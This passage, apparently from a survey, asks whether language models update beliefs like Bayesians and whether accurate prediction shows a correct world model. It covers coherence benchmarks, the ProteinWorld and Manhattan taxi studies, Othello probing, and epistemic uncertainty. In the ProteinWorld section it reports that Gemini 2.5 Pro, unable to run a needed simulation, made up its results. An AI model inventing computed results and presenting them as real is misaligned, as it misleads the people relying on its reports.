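| 50 | 0.8 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| 60 | 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.42 |
| 70 | 0.2 | 0.63 | 0.31 |
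| 100 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

If the bias stays at 0.8, forgetting permanently reduces accuracy. The forgetting forecaster's forecast keeps fluctuating around 0.75, and it loses about 0.03 bits per flip compared with someone who knows the bias. The standard Bayesian's extra loss is about 0.007 bits per flip after 100 flips and keeps falling.

Zhang and colleagues gave language models 100 rolls of a loaded die whose favoured face changed halfway through, and 100 draws from a Gaussian whose mean jumped from 2 to −2. They tested Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), Mistral (7 billion) and Gemma 2 (2 billion), each with and without instruction tuning. For each model, they chose the γ whose forecasts were closest to the model's in KL divergence. The chosen γ was below 1 in every case, and lower for the instruction-tuned versions, so those versions discounted earlier observations faster.

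The distance between a model and its best-fitting filter was usually less than 13% of the total error, which Zhang and colleagues take as evidence that the models follow the filter closely. But the rest of the total is the filter's own distance from the truth, which is large just after a sudden change, so a model can depart considerably from the filter and still stay under 13%. Zhang and colleagues are also inconsistent about the cause. In the introduction they describe accuracy as unrelated to the amount of attention on past evidence, but in their analysis of Llama they report a correlation of −0.85 between this attention and the distance from the filter.

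The source changed in every test, so the experiments don't show whether the models discount old evidence when the source stays the same. A Bayesian whose prior allows for sudden changes would also discount old evidence after a change, but much less during a long stable period.

Forgetting might explain some of the martingale failures. If a forecaster with γ = 0.9 gives heads a probability of 0.7 after a long run of real flips and then generates its own flips, its forecast will average 0.63 after 25 simulated flips and 0.54 after 100, because it forgets the real evidence and replaces it with weaker simulated evidence. This fits the finding that longer continuations fail more often. However, most models passed with 25 flips, which suggests they forget more slowly than this, and neither study tested whether forgetting causes the failures.

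### The order of the evidence and the size of the update

A forecaster that forgets will also give different answers when the same evidence comes in a different order. In the two-coin example with γ = 0.9, the forecast probability of heads is 0.637 after heads-heads-tails, 0.668 after heads-tails-heads, and 0.692 after tails-heads-heads. The average of the three, 0.665, is closer to the exact value of 0.68 than the first forecast is.

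Chlon, Sheaib and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLMs are Bayesian, in Expectation, not in Realization* that language models' forecasts are Bayesian on average over the possible orderings of the evidence, although they violate the martingale property. This suggests repairing forecasts for exchangeable data by shuffling the evidence several times and averaging the results. Each shuffle requires another query, and the repair doesn't work when order matters, as it does for an agent that can swap its coin between flips.

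A second kind of consistency test compares a model's change of belief with the change its own likelihoods require. For two hypotheses c₁ and c₂ and evidence x, Bayes' rule implies

log [P(c₁ | x) / P(c₂ | x)] − log [P(c₁) / P(c₂)] = log [P(x | c₁) / P(x | c₂)]

The left side is the observed update and the right side is the expected one. For example, after heads, heads, tails, the odds in favour of the 0.8 coin should rise by a factor of four. In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) define a "Bayesian coherence coefficient" as the correlation between the two sides. They took the prior, likelihood and posterior from the probabilities that a model gives to phrases, with a separate query for each. The data cover ten topics, each with at least five competing hypotheses, 20 pieces of evidence and three conversation histories, giving 6,460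 comparisons.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Coherence | Slope of observed on expected updates | Updates in the right direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 | 0.477 | 0.351 | 64.4% |
| GPT-2 | 1.6 | 0.595 | 0.329 | 67.9% |
| Llama 3 | 1.2 | 0.658 | 0.381 | 73.8% |
| Llama 3 | 8.0 | 0.739 | 0.457 | 74.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.1 | 0.667 | 0.390 | 74.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14.8 | 0.743 | 0.482 | 75.8% |

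Coherence rose with scale in all five model families, apart from one reversal within GPT-2, and its correlation with the logarithm of the parameter count was 0.906. It also rose with scores on four of six general benchmarks. But coherence is itself a correlation, so it doesn't measure whether updates are the right size. A model that always moved its log odds half as far as Bayes' rule requires would still have a perfect coherence of 1.

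The slopes show that the updates were too small. A model that followed Bayes' rule would have a slope of 1, but even the largest Qwen model had a slope below 0.5, and it updated in the wrong direction about a quarter of the time. Random errors in measuring the expected updates may explain some of this shortfall, because they would flatten the slope even for a model that updates correctly. Imran and colleagues suspect the cause is related to the evidence phrases, which were much less probable than the hypotheses. They tested only models without instruction tuning, up to about 15 billion parameters, so the trend may not continue in larger models or in those that people use as assistants.

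### Inferring the latent variable without using it

*BayesBench*, by Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), tests whether a model that has inferred a latent variable also uses it to predict. The authors tested seven instruction-tuned models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. They measured each model's beliefs by the probabilities it assigned to multiple-choice answers, and rotated the order of the answers to cancel any bias toward a position.

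In the simplest task, a coin has a bias of 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, and the model predicts the next flip after each of 100 flips. The small models' forecasts stayed too close to 0.5. The larger models separated the three coins more clearly, but their forecasts were often close to 0 or 1 when the Bayesian forecast was moderate. Samanta and colleagues connect these extreme forecasts with earlier findings that training after the initial text prediction makes models overconfident. That could also explain why Imran and colleagues, who tested models without such training, found updates that were too small.

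Gupta and colleagues (2025) reported in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* that forecasts approach the exact posterior after enough flips, and that the remaining error comes from the prior. Samanta and colleagues find that this agreement depends much more on circumstances. For small models, even presenting the flips one at a time in a conversation instead of all in one prompt could visibly change the forecasts.

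In the second task, the latent variable is a type of film viewer. The researchers derived four types from real film ratings, replaced the titles and genres with neutral labels, and gave the model each type's average rating for each film. The model then saw 50 ratings from one viewer and had to infer the viewer's type and predict the viewer's rating of another film. The table gives the total variation distance from the Bayesian answer, which ranges from 0 (perfect agreement) to 1.

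| Model | Distance on the viewer's type | Distance on the predicted rating |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 3 billion | 0.614 | 0.281 |
| Qwen, 3 billion | 0.613 | 0.367 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 0.558 | 0.498 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 0.619 | 0.397 |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 0.514 | 0.565 |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 0.473 | 0.657 |
| Llama, 70 billion | 0.454 | 0.530 |

The larger models were generally better at inferring the viewer's type, but their rating forecasts were further from the Bayesian forecast. An agent choosing a film to recommend would need the rating forecast, so a larger model could be a worse world model in this task.

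The table probably overstates the problem, because the Bayesian knew how each type's ratings were distributed, while the models knew only the averages. Suppose a type gives a film three stars 30% of the time, four stars 40% of the time and five stars 30% of the time. A model that knows only the average and puts all its probability on four stars has a distance of 0.6, although its average is exactly right. Larger models might be further from the Bayesian mainly because they are more confident. Samanta and colleagues also found that the error in the average rating generally fell or levelled off as the models saw more ratings. When they told each model which type it had judged most likely, some predictions improved, but only modestly and unevenly.

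A similar gap appeared in a medical task, where a simulated patient describes symptoms accurately, exaggerates them, plays them down or insists on a self-diagnosis. By the middle of the conversation, the strongest models gave the patient's true style a probability of about 0.8, but their errors about the urgency of the case stayed about the same. Even with accurate patients, the models classified between 54% and 95% of "urgent" cases as emergencies. Five of the seven models gave the correct level of urgency a probability 0.05 to 0.17 lower when they took part in the conversation than when they only read the same facts.

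*Partition, Prompt, Aggregate* reports a related inconsistency. By the law of total probability, an estimate for a whole population must equal the weighted average of the estimates for its parts. Language models often violate this, and averaging their estimates for the parts works better than asking about the whole directly. *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) documents a further gap between agents' beliefs and their actions. In strategic games, where the opponent's type is the latent variable, *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) finds that belief updates become less Bayesian as the interaction goes on.

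### When exact updating gives worse answers

Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in a study from Apple titled *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, found that correcting a model's incoherent updates by applying Bayes' rule to its own prior and likelihoods often makes its answers worse. They compared several ways for a model to take in evidence. Some gave nearly Bayesian updates, while others seemed to use a learned heuristic that often did better on the task than exact updating.

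To make the comparison, researchers ask a model for its prior, likelihoods and posterior. Bayes' rule determines what posterior should follow from the first two, and the KL divergence between that posterior and the one the model reports measures how far the model departs from the rule. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) describes how Chen and colleagues used four fixed hypotheses. The measure tests only coherence, because it requires no outside knowledge of the right answer. Task performance then shows whether coherence was useful.

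If a model's prior and likelihoods matched the world, no heuristic could beat the exact posterior on average, because the exact posterior has the lowest expected log loss and leads to the best decisions. So when a heuristic consistently beats it, the prior or the likelihoods must be wrong. Chen and colleagues therefore conclude that the models' beliefs about the world are misspecified.

For example, suppose that three news reports support a claim with a prior probability of 0.5, and that a model considers each report four times as likely if the claim is true. If the model treats the reports as independent, it multiplies the odds by 64 and arrives at 0.985. But if all three reports repeat a single source, they count as one report, and the correct answer is 0.8. A model that instead answers 0.85 violates Bayes' rule given its own probabilities, yet its expected extra loss is only 0.013 bits,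 compared with 0.5 bits for the exact calculation. The exact calculation does worse because it compounds the mistaken assumption of independence with each report.

A less pessimistic explanation is that the likelihoods a model states when asked may be worse than the knowledge it draws on when it answers directly. The stated likelihoods would then be misspecified, even if the direct forecasts were not. Either way, applying Bayes' rule correctly to the stated likelihoods would not repair the forecasts. In *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models*, Bervoets, Faure and Renou (2025) prove more generally that non-Bayesian updating can outperform Bayesian updating when the learner's model is wrong. They therefore object to treating every departure from Bayes' rule as a bias or error.

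### Letting the model reason and run code

Most of these tests require an immediate answer, so a model can't work through the calculation first. Filbry and colleagues tested what happens when it can. They first checked whether the models' probabilities made sense, using Dutch books, which are sets of bets that look fair by someone's own probabilities but guarantee a loss. For example, someone who gives probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 to two outcomes that can't both happen will pay 1.10 for a pair of bets that return at most 1.

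They tested three models on 30 sets of questions about future events. When they asked each question in a separate conversation, more than half of the sets allowed a Dutch book for nearly every model and type of inconsistency. When they asked the questions in the same conversation, the share fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one set in 30 for Gemma 4. A model can make each answer consistent with its earlier ones in the same conversation, but it has no access to its answers in other conversations.

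The main tests use two games. In the first, the model has up to 20 yes-or-no questions to identify an animal. The Bayesian reference uses the model's own judgement of how well each answer fits each animal, so this game again tests coherence. In the second, ProteinWorld, the model must identify which of eight fictional proteins a sample contains. The prompt gives the prior, the rules of six possible experiments, and the distribution of eight properties for each protein, so the correct posterior doesn't depend on the model's knowledge. The model chose its own questions and experiments, and each game had 40 runs.

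Without reasoning, Qwen 2.5 (32 billion parameters), Phi-4, two versions of Gemma 4, and Qwen 3.6 all failed in both games. Their posteriors moved far from the Bayesian ones after a few observations. By the end, a Bayesian agent that chose its own experiments gave the true answer at least 30 percentage points more probability than any model did.

Filbry and colleagues work through a small example with four proteins that are equally likely before the experiment. The experiment measures one property and gives −1.466. For the protein "Xylocorein", this property has mean −0.784 and variance 0.430, so the likelihood of this result is 0.354. For "Nebulase", the mean is 0.943 and the variance 0.808, so the likelihood is 0.012. The result practically rules out the other two proteins.

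| Protein | Gemma 4 without reasoning | Gemma 4 with reasoning | Exact posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xylocorein | 0.643 | 0.967 | 0.967 |
| Nebulase | 0.357 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| Thalassogen | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Cryovitin | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Without reasoning, the model picked the right protein but gave it odds of less than 2 to 1 over Nebulase, when the correct odds were 29 to 1. With reasoning, it wrote out each likelihood, multiplied it by the prior and rescaled the results. The three models that support reasoning all came close to the exact posterior in this version of ProteinWorld, however many experiments they had seen, and the larger Gemma 4 matched the Bayesian agent's performance throughout. The remaining errors were arithmetic slips or answers that reached the length limit. In the animal game, the larger Gemma 4 stayed mostly coherent for about ten questions.

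Reasoning failed in a harder version where the properties depend on each other in complicated ways and the likelihoods have no formula. Gemini 2.5 Pro set up the problem correctly and correctly identified the need for a Monte Carlo simulation, which estimates a probability by averaging over many random samples, but it had no way to run one and made up the results. When Filbry and colleagues told it not to simulate, it replaced some uncertain properties with their averages and wrongly ruled out two proteins. With access to Python, it wrote a correct program and ran it with a million samples for each protein. The table shows another four-protein case after two experiments.

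| Protein | Reference posterior | Reasoning and code | Reasoning only | Reasoning, told not to simulate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 0.360 | 0.372 | 0.102 | 0.546 |
| Somatoplexin | 0.261 | 0.266 | 0.847 | 0.000 |
| Glycorectin | 0.216 | 0.214 | 0.008 | 0.454 |
| Luminase | 0.162 | 0.148 | 0.043 | 0.000 |

The zeros in the last column are especially harmful because Bayes' rule can never raise a probability from zero, so later experiments could not bring the two proteins back into consideration. With code, the model matched the Bayesian agent's performance on the full eight-protein task as well. Gemma 4 did not make up simulation results in the same situation, so not all reasoning models fail this way. Gemini 2.5 Pro was more than a year old when the study appeared.

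Reasoning with code produces Bayesian forecasts through a fresh calculation for each set of data, which makes it much slower than amortised inference. The models often reached the right posterior and then spent thousands more tokens checking it. That delay may be acceptable for a scientist's assistant that updates its beliefs after each experiment, but a planner that simulates thousands of futures would face it at every step.

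ProteinWorld also doesn't test for the problem that Chen and colleagues found, because its prompts supply correct likelihoods and the model only has to calculate with them. In most real tasks, the model has to estimate how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis. If it treats three reports from one source as independent evidence, calculating more carefully won't correct the error.

### Training the model or keeping its beliefs outside it

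Another approach is to train the model to give Bayesian answers in a single pass. Qiu and colleagues (*Bayesian teaching enables probabilistic reasoning in large language models*, 2026) fine-tuned models on the answers of an ideal Bayesian assistant. Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. The fine-tuned models became better at recommending products or services to a user over several rounds. This is also amortised inference, but the prior comes from the Bayesian assistant instead of the unknown mixture in ordinary text.

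Samanta and colleagues point out that Qiu and colleagues mainly measured how often a trained model agreed with the assistant's choices. Two forecasters can make the same choice with very different beliefs. For instance, an agent rewarded for each head would keep its coin whether it forecast a 0.68 or a 0.95 chance of heads. Agreement on choices may be enough for that decision, but a planner that weighs a small chance of a large loss needs the probabilities themselves.

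As the title of *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) suggests, such training is probably limited by the model's beliefs. A model can learn to combine its beliefs correctly, but if they are wrong, the result will be too.

*From Drift to Coherence* (2026) aims to stabilise beliefs directly. It extends the martingale test by using a model's full probability distribution at each step instead of estimating it from samples. This separates real drift in the forecast from sampling noise and shows how the forecast changes as the model reads its own output. Stability alone is a limited goal, because a forecast that never changes is stable but ignores real evidence.

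In a third approach, the language model supplies hypotheses and judges how well they fit the evidence, while a separate, ordinary program stores the probabilities and applies Bayes' rule. Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026) argue for this kind of arrangement in their position paper *Agentic AI Orchestration Should Be Bayes-Consistent*, where "orchestration" means the software that coordinates an agent's models and tools.

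*AutoDiscovery* (2025), a system that searches for scientific findings, asks a language model for its belief in a hypothesis before an experiment and for the belief that the experimental evidence alone would justify, then combines the two by formula. In one example, the model started with a strong belief in the hypothesis. When it updated on the evidence by itself, its belief fell to 0.51, as if it had no prior. The formula gave 0.74. The formula preserved the prior in this example, but whether 0.74 was the better answer depends on whether the strong initial belief was justified.

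Filbry and colleagues found that when their reasoning models handled the whole update themselves, they did about as well as BED-LLM, a system that fixes much of the probabilistic model in outside software. They still recommend storing the belief state outside the language model. The model would reason and run code to update the stored copy, which would keep its answers consistent across conversations and let people inspect its current beliefs.

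## Does accurate prediction show that a model has the world's structure right?

Accurate prediction does not show that a model has the world's structure right, because a model with the wrong structure can predict equally well on the data used to test it. This matters for planning, which requires predictions about situations that the data may not contain. Some networks do learn the right structure, especially when their training data show many kinds of behaviour. An agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals requiring many steps must also have learned it.

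### How a low loss can hide a wrong structure

Errors on rare histories add very little to the average loss, and errors about actions the agent never takes add nothing. In the game where an agent can swap its coin for the other one, a model that ignores swaps forecasts badly after a swap. But if the agent never swaps, this model has the same loss as one that handles swaps correctly, however much data there is.

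*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives a more extreme example, based on Connect-4. Two players take turns dropping discs into seven columns until the board is full. A model that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 contains no information about the board, but all its moves are legal until a column fills up. With 1,000 rows, 99.3% of all possible boards have no full column. If the players choose at random among the open columns, 1/7 is also the exact Bayesian forecast for each column on those boards.

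### Two tests from automata theory

Vafa and colleagues study worlds that can be described by a deterministic finite automaton, which has a finite set of states and rules for which moves each state allows and which state each move leads to. By the Myhill-Nerode theorem, for any two different states in the smallest automaton for a world, some sequence of moves is legal from one and illegal from the other. The shortest such sequence may be long, so a test that checks only the next move can miss the difference.

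The compression test checks whether the model allows the same continuations after two histories that lead to the same state. The distinction test looks for the shortest continuations that separate histories leading to different states. Its recall is the share of the true separating continuations that the model also separates, and its precision is the share of the model's separating continuations that are correct. In both tests, a model allows a continuation if it gives each move a probability above 1%.

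### Directions for taxis in Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues applied these tests to transformers that had learned to give directions in Manhattan. They generated routes between the start and end points of real taxi rides, on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave the start and destination, then the compass direction of every turn. They trained one transformer on shortest routes, a second on shortest routes under randomly varied traffic, and a third on random walks.

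All three networks did very well by ordinary measures. Almost every next turn they predicted was legal, and between 96% and 99% of their complete routes were valid. The first network found the shortest route for 97% of new pairs of start and destination. A linear map from the networks' activations correctly identified the current intersection at least 91% of the time.

To test navigation, the researchers sometimes replaced a network's chosen turn with a random legal one, always leaving a valid way to the destination. The last three columns show the share of routes that were valid when 0%, 1% or 10% of turns were replaced.

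| Training routes | Compression | Distinction: precision | Distinction: recall | No detours | 1% detours | 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% |
| Shortest, varied traffic | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% |

A single detour usually made the first network fail. Its training routes averaged about 38 turns, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, roughly a third of routes would include one, and the network failed on 31%. The network was trained on shortest routes, which contain no detours, so it had no practice recovering from one.

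The distinction scores of the first two networks are hard to interpret. The test compares the turns a network allows with all legal turns. An exact Bayesian forecaster trained on shortest routes would also score badly, because it would give no probability to legal turns that lead away from the destination. Random walks include all kinds of legal turns, so the third network's compression score of 0.50 is better evidence of an inconsistent map. But the score is strict, because a single mismatch among 30 sampled continuations counts as a failure. The same network handled detours almost perfectly, and 74% of its routes were still valid when random turns replaced three quarters of its choices.

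Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw a map that would make the third network's routes possible. They used 6,400 routes between random points, about 20% of them invalid, and added a false street only where no real one fitted the directions. The resulting map included streets labelled northwest that headed east, and others that would need flyovers to cross their neighbours. A map drawn from correct routes with random errors added at the same rate was much closer to the real one. The network's errors were therefore more than occasional mistakes in following a correct map.

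Language models showed a similar inconsistency on puzzles about where three people are sitting. The state here is the set of seatings that the clues leave open, a simple kind of belief state. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the full arrangement, but its compression score was 0.21 because it often judged a new statement possible after one set of clues and impossible after another set that left the same seatings open. The best of the eight models, all from 2024 or earlier, scored 0.53.

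### Planetary orbits without Newton's law

A network can also predict well without learning anything it can reuse on a related task. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, simulated ten million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the positions of the planets. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variance in new systems. Even 100 steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming the planet had not moved.

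The researchers then fine-tuned the network to predict the gravitational force on each planet. By Newton's law, this force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its star and r is the distance between them. A network that had learned to use Newton's mechanics should need only a few examples to predict this force. But after training on the true force at 1% of the points in our solar system's orbits, the network predicted the force poorly at other points.

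In a larger test, the researchers used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits the data, to summarise the network's predicted forces. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, all wrong. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), so distance had no effect. A simple nearest-neighbour method given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law from every sample.

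These are short formulas fitted to inaccurate predictions, so they may not describe any calculation in the network. The comparison also favours the nearest-neighbour method because it was given the masses. A planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit around a much heavier star, so the network could not infer it from positions. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by training on two force values from each test orbit, so the network only had to learn how force changes with distance. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass and again found a wrong law, m₁/eʳ.

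Johannes Kepler predicted orbits from ellipses before Isaac Newton explained them with forces. A loss based on positions does not reward a network for learning the forces as well. This may partly explain the failure, but a follow-up study, *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), describes the reason as unclear.

Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned networks that had learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. They gave each board a random label of 0 or 1, trained the networks on 100 examples, and checked how they labelled other move sequences. The networks tended to treat different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. The transformer scored 0.46 at telling boards apart when the legal moves were the same and 0.63 when the legal moves differed, where 1 is ideal. The transformer seems to have relied more on the information needed to predict the next move than on the complete board.

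Some knowledge of the board did carry over to other tasks. A transformer first trained to predict moves correctly identified which colour had more discs 96% of the time, compared with 75% for one that started from random weights. This conflicts with Vafa and colleagues' broader claim that the networks do not use the board on new tasks. Random labels are a harsher test, because one board's label doesn't help predict another's.

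### Reading and editing the board inside a network

Other researchers looked for the Othello board directly in a network's activations. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) studied a transformer trained only on lists of moves, without any information about the rules or the board. Small additional networks could recover the state of the board from its activations, and editing the activations could control its predictions in certain situations. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that a linear map is enough to recover the board if each disc is labelled as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. Adding a vector to the activations was then enough to edit the board they represent and change the network's moves to match.

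Editing a network's internal representations gives stronger evidence than reading them, because a network may hold information that it never uses. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes another study of Othello networks, in which deep networks used their representation of the board but shallow ones did not.

These findings are compatible with the failures in Manhattan, because the edited network had learned from synthetic games with random legal moves. This network scored 0.98 for compression in Vafa and colleagues' tests from automata theory. When random legal moves replaced 10% of its choices, 97% of its games stayed legal. A version trained on championship games scored 0.00 for compression, and only 5% of its games stayed legal under the same replacement. The usual tests had shown little difference between the two networks.

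A compression score of zero does not prove that the championship network had the board wrong. Suppose that two openings lead to the same board, but cautious players prefer one and aggressive players the other. A Bayesian predictor would infer the players' style from the opening and forecast different moves, so it would fail the test even if it had the board right. The varied traffic in the taxi experiment has the same effect, because a driver's earlier turns reveal which streets are slow. Illegal moves after a detour are harder to explain this way.

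Training on random behaviour produced the better model in both Manhattan and Othello. In Manhattan, part of the advantage could come from the amount of data, since the random walks contained 4.7 billion tokens and the shortest routes 120 million. But the varied-traffic network was trained on 1.7 billion tokens and had as many parameters as the random-walk network, and it did no better than the network trained on plain shortest routes.

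More recent evidence comes from networks that predict two interacting agents. Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, generated data from pairs of simple automata, each of which received the other's output as input. If an observer's beliefs about the two hidden states start out independent, they stay independent, so the observer can track each agent separately. With three hidden states per agent and three possible symbols from the second agent, this takes 10 numbers, compared with 26 for tracking the agents jointly.

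In the main experiment, a transformer kept the two beliefs in separate parts of its residual stream, where a linear map recovered them almost perfectly (R² of at least 0.992). Replacing one agent's belief with one from another sequence moved the forecast about 98% of the way to the Bayesian forecast for the new belief. This worked for only some processes. Ehrlich and colleagues also prove that any sequence of paired symbols can be described as two agents in feedback, so such a description need not match how the data arose.

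### What an agent's abilities imply about its model

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, start from what an agent can do instead of what a network can predict. They prove that anyone who can observe an agent's choices for a wide enough range of goals can reconstruct a model of its environment. The proof makes these assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities. Every state is reachable from every other.
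- The agent sees the full state and always makes the same choice given the same history and goal.
- A goal can be a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between several such sequences. The number n is the goal's depth.
- For every goal up to this depth, the agent's probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible, where δ is its failure rate.

Let P be the true probability that action a leads from state s to state s′, and let P̂ be the estimate from the agent's choices. For any depth n greater than 1, the theorem gives

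|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

The estimate comes from offering the agent a choice between two goals. Both require it to keep returning to s and taking action a until it has done so n times. The first goal is to reach s′ on at most r of those attempts, and the second is to reach it on more than r. An optimal agent picks the goal it is more likely to achieve, so as r increases, it switches from the second goal to the first when r reaches the median number of successes. With ten attempts and a true probability of 0.8, it switches at r = 8, and an observer can then conclude that P is between about 0.74 and 0.84. This range narrows with more attempts and widens if the agent sometimes chooses badly.

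For P = 0.8, the bound on the error is as follows.

| Goal depth | Failure rate 0.1 | Failure rate 0.5 | Failure rate 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.189 | 0.253 | 0.566 |
| 101 | 0.060 | 0.080 | 0.179 |
| 1,001 | 0.019 | 0.025 | 0.057 |

Even an agent with a high failure rate must have an accurate model if it meets the condition for very long goals. The guarantee is weaker for rare events. If P is 0.001, the depth is 101 and the failure rate is 0.1, the error bound is 0.0047, nearly five times the probability. The agent's choices could then be consistent with a model in which the event is impossible, which would be dangerous if the event were a serious accident.

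Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. The average error of the recovered model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n was the greatest goal depth at which the agent's average failure rate stayed below 4%.

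The theorem's bound is weak for agents with short horizons. At a depth of two, with P = 0.8 and a failure rate of 0.1, the bound is 0.60, which is almost useless. A second theorem shows that if an agent cares only about the result of its next action, even perfect choices reveal nothing about the size of a transition probability. For example, an agent that earns a reward only if the next flip is heads needs to know only which coin is more likely to land heads. It would make the same choice whether the probabilities were 0.68 and 0.32 or 0.51 and 0.49.

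This is consistent with the taxi results. Each network had a single goal, reaching the destination, so the theorem did not require it to contain a map. The theorem also leaves open what an agent must know when it cannot see the full state and so needs a belief state. It shows that the agent's choices contain enough information to reconstruct a model, but does not show that the agent plans with one.

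### Models that cover only one agent's behaviour

In *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026) explain how a model can predict an agent's experience perfectly and still be inadequate as a model of the agent's environment. A full model of the environment has to predict what follows from any sequence of actions, while a model of the agent and environment together has to predict only the sequences that this particular agent produces.

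Their example resembles the two-coin game. Before each flip, the agent either keeps its coin or exchanges it for one drawn at random from the two types. If it can keep the same coin for any number of flips, the odds in favour of the 0.8 coin can be any power of four, so a full model needs infinitely many states. Suppose instead that the agent follows a fixed rule of flipping each coin two or three times before drawing again. Five states are then enough to predict everything that will happen.

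From these five states, Baltieri and colleagues build what they call a support-restricted model of the environment. It gives correct predictions for actions that the agent might take and returns a special failure symbol for any other action, which requires a sixth state. They prove that a joint model of the agent and environment always determines the restricted model, which needs at most one more state than the joint model. Neither model can predict the tenth flip of the same coin, although its outcome has a definite probability in the environment.

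Baltieri and colleagues analyse ideal models and do not test trained networks, but their distinction may explain the taxi results. A network trained on shortest routes needs to be right only about those routes, and a detour falls outside them. Random walks include many more journeys, so a network trained on them has to learn more of the map. Unlike the restricted model, an ordinary trained network has no failure symbol, so it still outputs a probability for every turn after a detour, even if its training data included no similar journey.

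## Does a trained model know what it does not know?

Ordinary training does not give a model a reliable measure of how much of its uncertainty comes from a lack of data. It produces one setting of the weights, whose forecasts show how uncertain an outcome is but not whether more data would reduce that uncertainty. Other methods, such as training many networks and comparing their forecasts, recover part of this information, but they are approximations whose quality varies on unfamiliar inputs and when data arrive in stages. A planner needs this information to give less weight to predictions for which the model has little evidence.

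### Chance and ignorance in the same forecast

Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, so more data would reduce it. The rest, called aleatoric uncertainty, comes from chance in the world itself. If an agent knows that a coin is fair, its uncertainty about the next flip is all aleatoric. If it doesn't know whether the coin's bias is 0.2 or 0.8, that uncertainty is epistemic, and enough flips would remove it.

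Before any flips, the forecast of heads is 0.5 for both the fair coin and the unknown one, with an entropy of 1 bit. Someone who knew the unknown coin's bias would still face 0.722 bits of uncertainty about each flip, so the epistemic part of that 1 bit is 0.278 bits, compared with zero for the fair coin. Separate forecasts of each flip, made in advance, cannot reveal this difference because they are all 0.5 for both coins.

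A joint forecast, which gives a probability to each whole sequence of outcomes, does distinguish the fair coin from the unknown one. The probability that ten flips all agree is 0.002 for the fair coin and 0.107 for the unknown coin. The unknown coin's flips tend to agree because they share a cause, which is also why early flips help predict later ones.

This can change a decision. Suppose an agent guesses each of ten flips, sees the result after each guess, and earns 1 for each correct guess. With the fair coin it expects to earn 5. With the unknown coin it can guess whichever side has come up more often, and it expects to earn 7.2. If the game costs 6 to play, the agent should play only with the unknown coin, even though its forecast for each separate flip is the same for both coins. For this reason, Ian Osband, Zheng Wen and others have argued for judging models by their joint forecasts.

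An image classifier with fixed weights treats the labels of two images as independent, as if it had nothing left to learn about how to classify them. To link the labels, one has to average over many settings of the weights, w:

P(y₁, y₂ | x₁, x₂, D) = ∫ P(y₁ | x₁, w) P(y₂ | x₂, w) P(w | D) dw

Here x₁ and x₂ are the images, y₁ and y₂ their labels, D the training data, and P(w | D) the posterior over weights. A network with a distribution over its weights is a Bayesian neural network. In-context learners can also link outcomes by using the first outcome as part of the input for the second forecast.

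### Gradient descent as a sampler

Ordinary training might supply samples from the posterior over weights. Models are usually trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient of the loss at each step from a small random batch of examples. The estimates are noisy because the batches differ, so if the learning rate (step size) stays constant, the weights approach a minimum of the loss and then keep moving around near it. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (Mandt, Hoffman and Blei, 2017) shows that this movement can resemble sampling from the posterior.

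Their argument makes four assumptions:

- The gradient noise is Gaussian, with covariance C/S, where S is the batch size.
- C is the same throughout the region where the weights move.
- The steps are small enough to treat as continuous motion.
- The loss near the minimum is a quadratic bowl with curvature matrix A, which slopes upward in every direction.

The weights then settle into a Gaussian distribution around the minimum, with a covariance Σ that satisfies

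ΣA + AΣ = (ε/S) C

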